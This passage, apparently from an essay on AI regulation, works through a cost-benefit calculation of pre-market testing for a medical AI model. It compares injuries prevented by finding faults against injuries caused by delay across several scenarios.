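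If one model in ten has a serious fault that would injure 40 patients a year for two years, and the trial finds 70 per cent of such faults, the trial prevents an average of 0.1 × 0.7 × 40 × 2, or 5.6 injuries. If the model would prevent 12 injuries a year by speeding up treatment, a three-month delay leads to three injuries that it would have prevented. The trial therefore prevents a net 2.6 injuries, at about €77,000 each. This result changes considerably with the assumptions.

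| Situation | Injuries prevented by finding faults | Injuries caused by delay | Net injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial as described | 5.6 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Hospitals would notice the fault within six months | 1.4 | 3.0 | −1.6 |
| Only one model in 50 has a serious fault | 1.1 | 3.0 | −1.9 |
| A test on old records finds 40% of faults without any delay | 3.2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Extra documents find 5% of faults and take a month | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 |

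The test on old records is weaker than the hospital trial but prevents more injuries because it causes no delay. The extra documents cause more injuries than they prevent, even if they cost the company nothing.

The cost of preventing each injury also depends on the number of patients. If hospitals used the model on ten times as many people, the trial would prevent 26 injuries for the same €200,000, or about €7,700 each. This is a reason to base the strictness of a test on how many people a system affects rather than on the size of the company, since a start-up's model can spread to hundreds of hospitals.

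The calculation leaves out sound models that fail the trial, and improvements that companies make because they know a trial is coming. For a credit model, the regulator would count wrongful refusals instead of injuries. A delay would matter little if the new model were only slightly better than the one the bank already uses.

Companies and notified bodies know roughly what a test costs and how long it takes. The other quantities are much less certain. By November 2024, 6.3 per cent of the AI devices on the FDA's list had been recalled, but even that figure is only a rough guide to how many have a serious fault.

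A regulator could learn more by running the proposed test on a random sample of systems already on sale. On the assumptions above, the hospital trial prevents more injuries than it causes if it finds a serious fault in more than about four of every 100 models (3 ÷ 80). The sample would miss faults that companies had already found and fixed, but an added test prevents the least harm when someone would soon have noticed the fault anyway.
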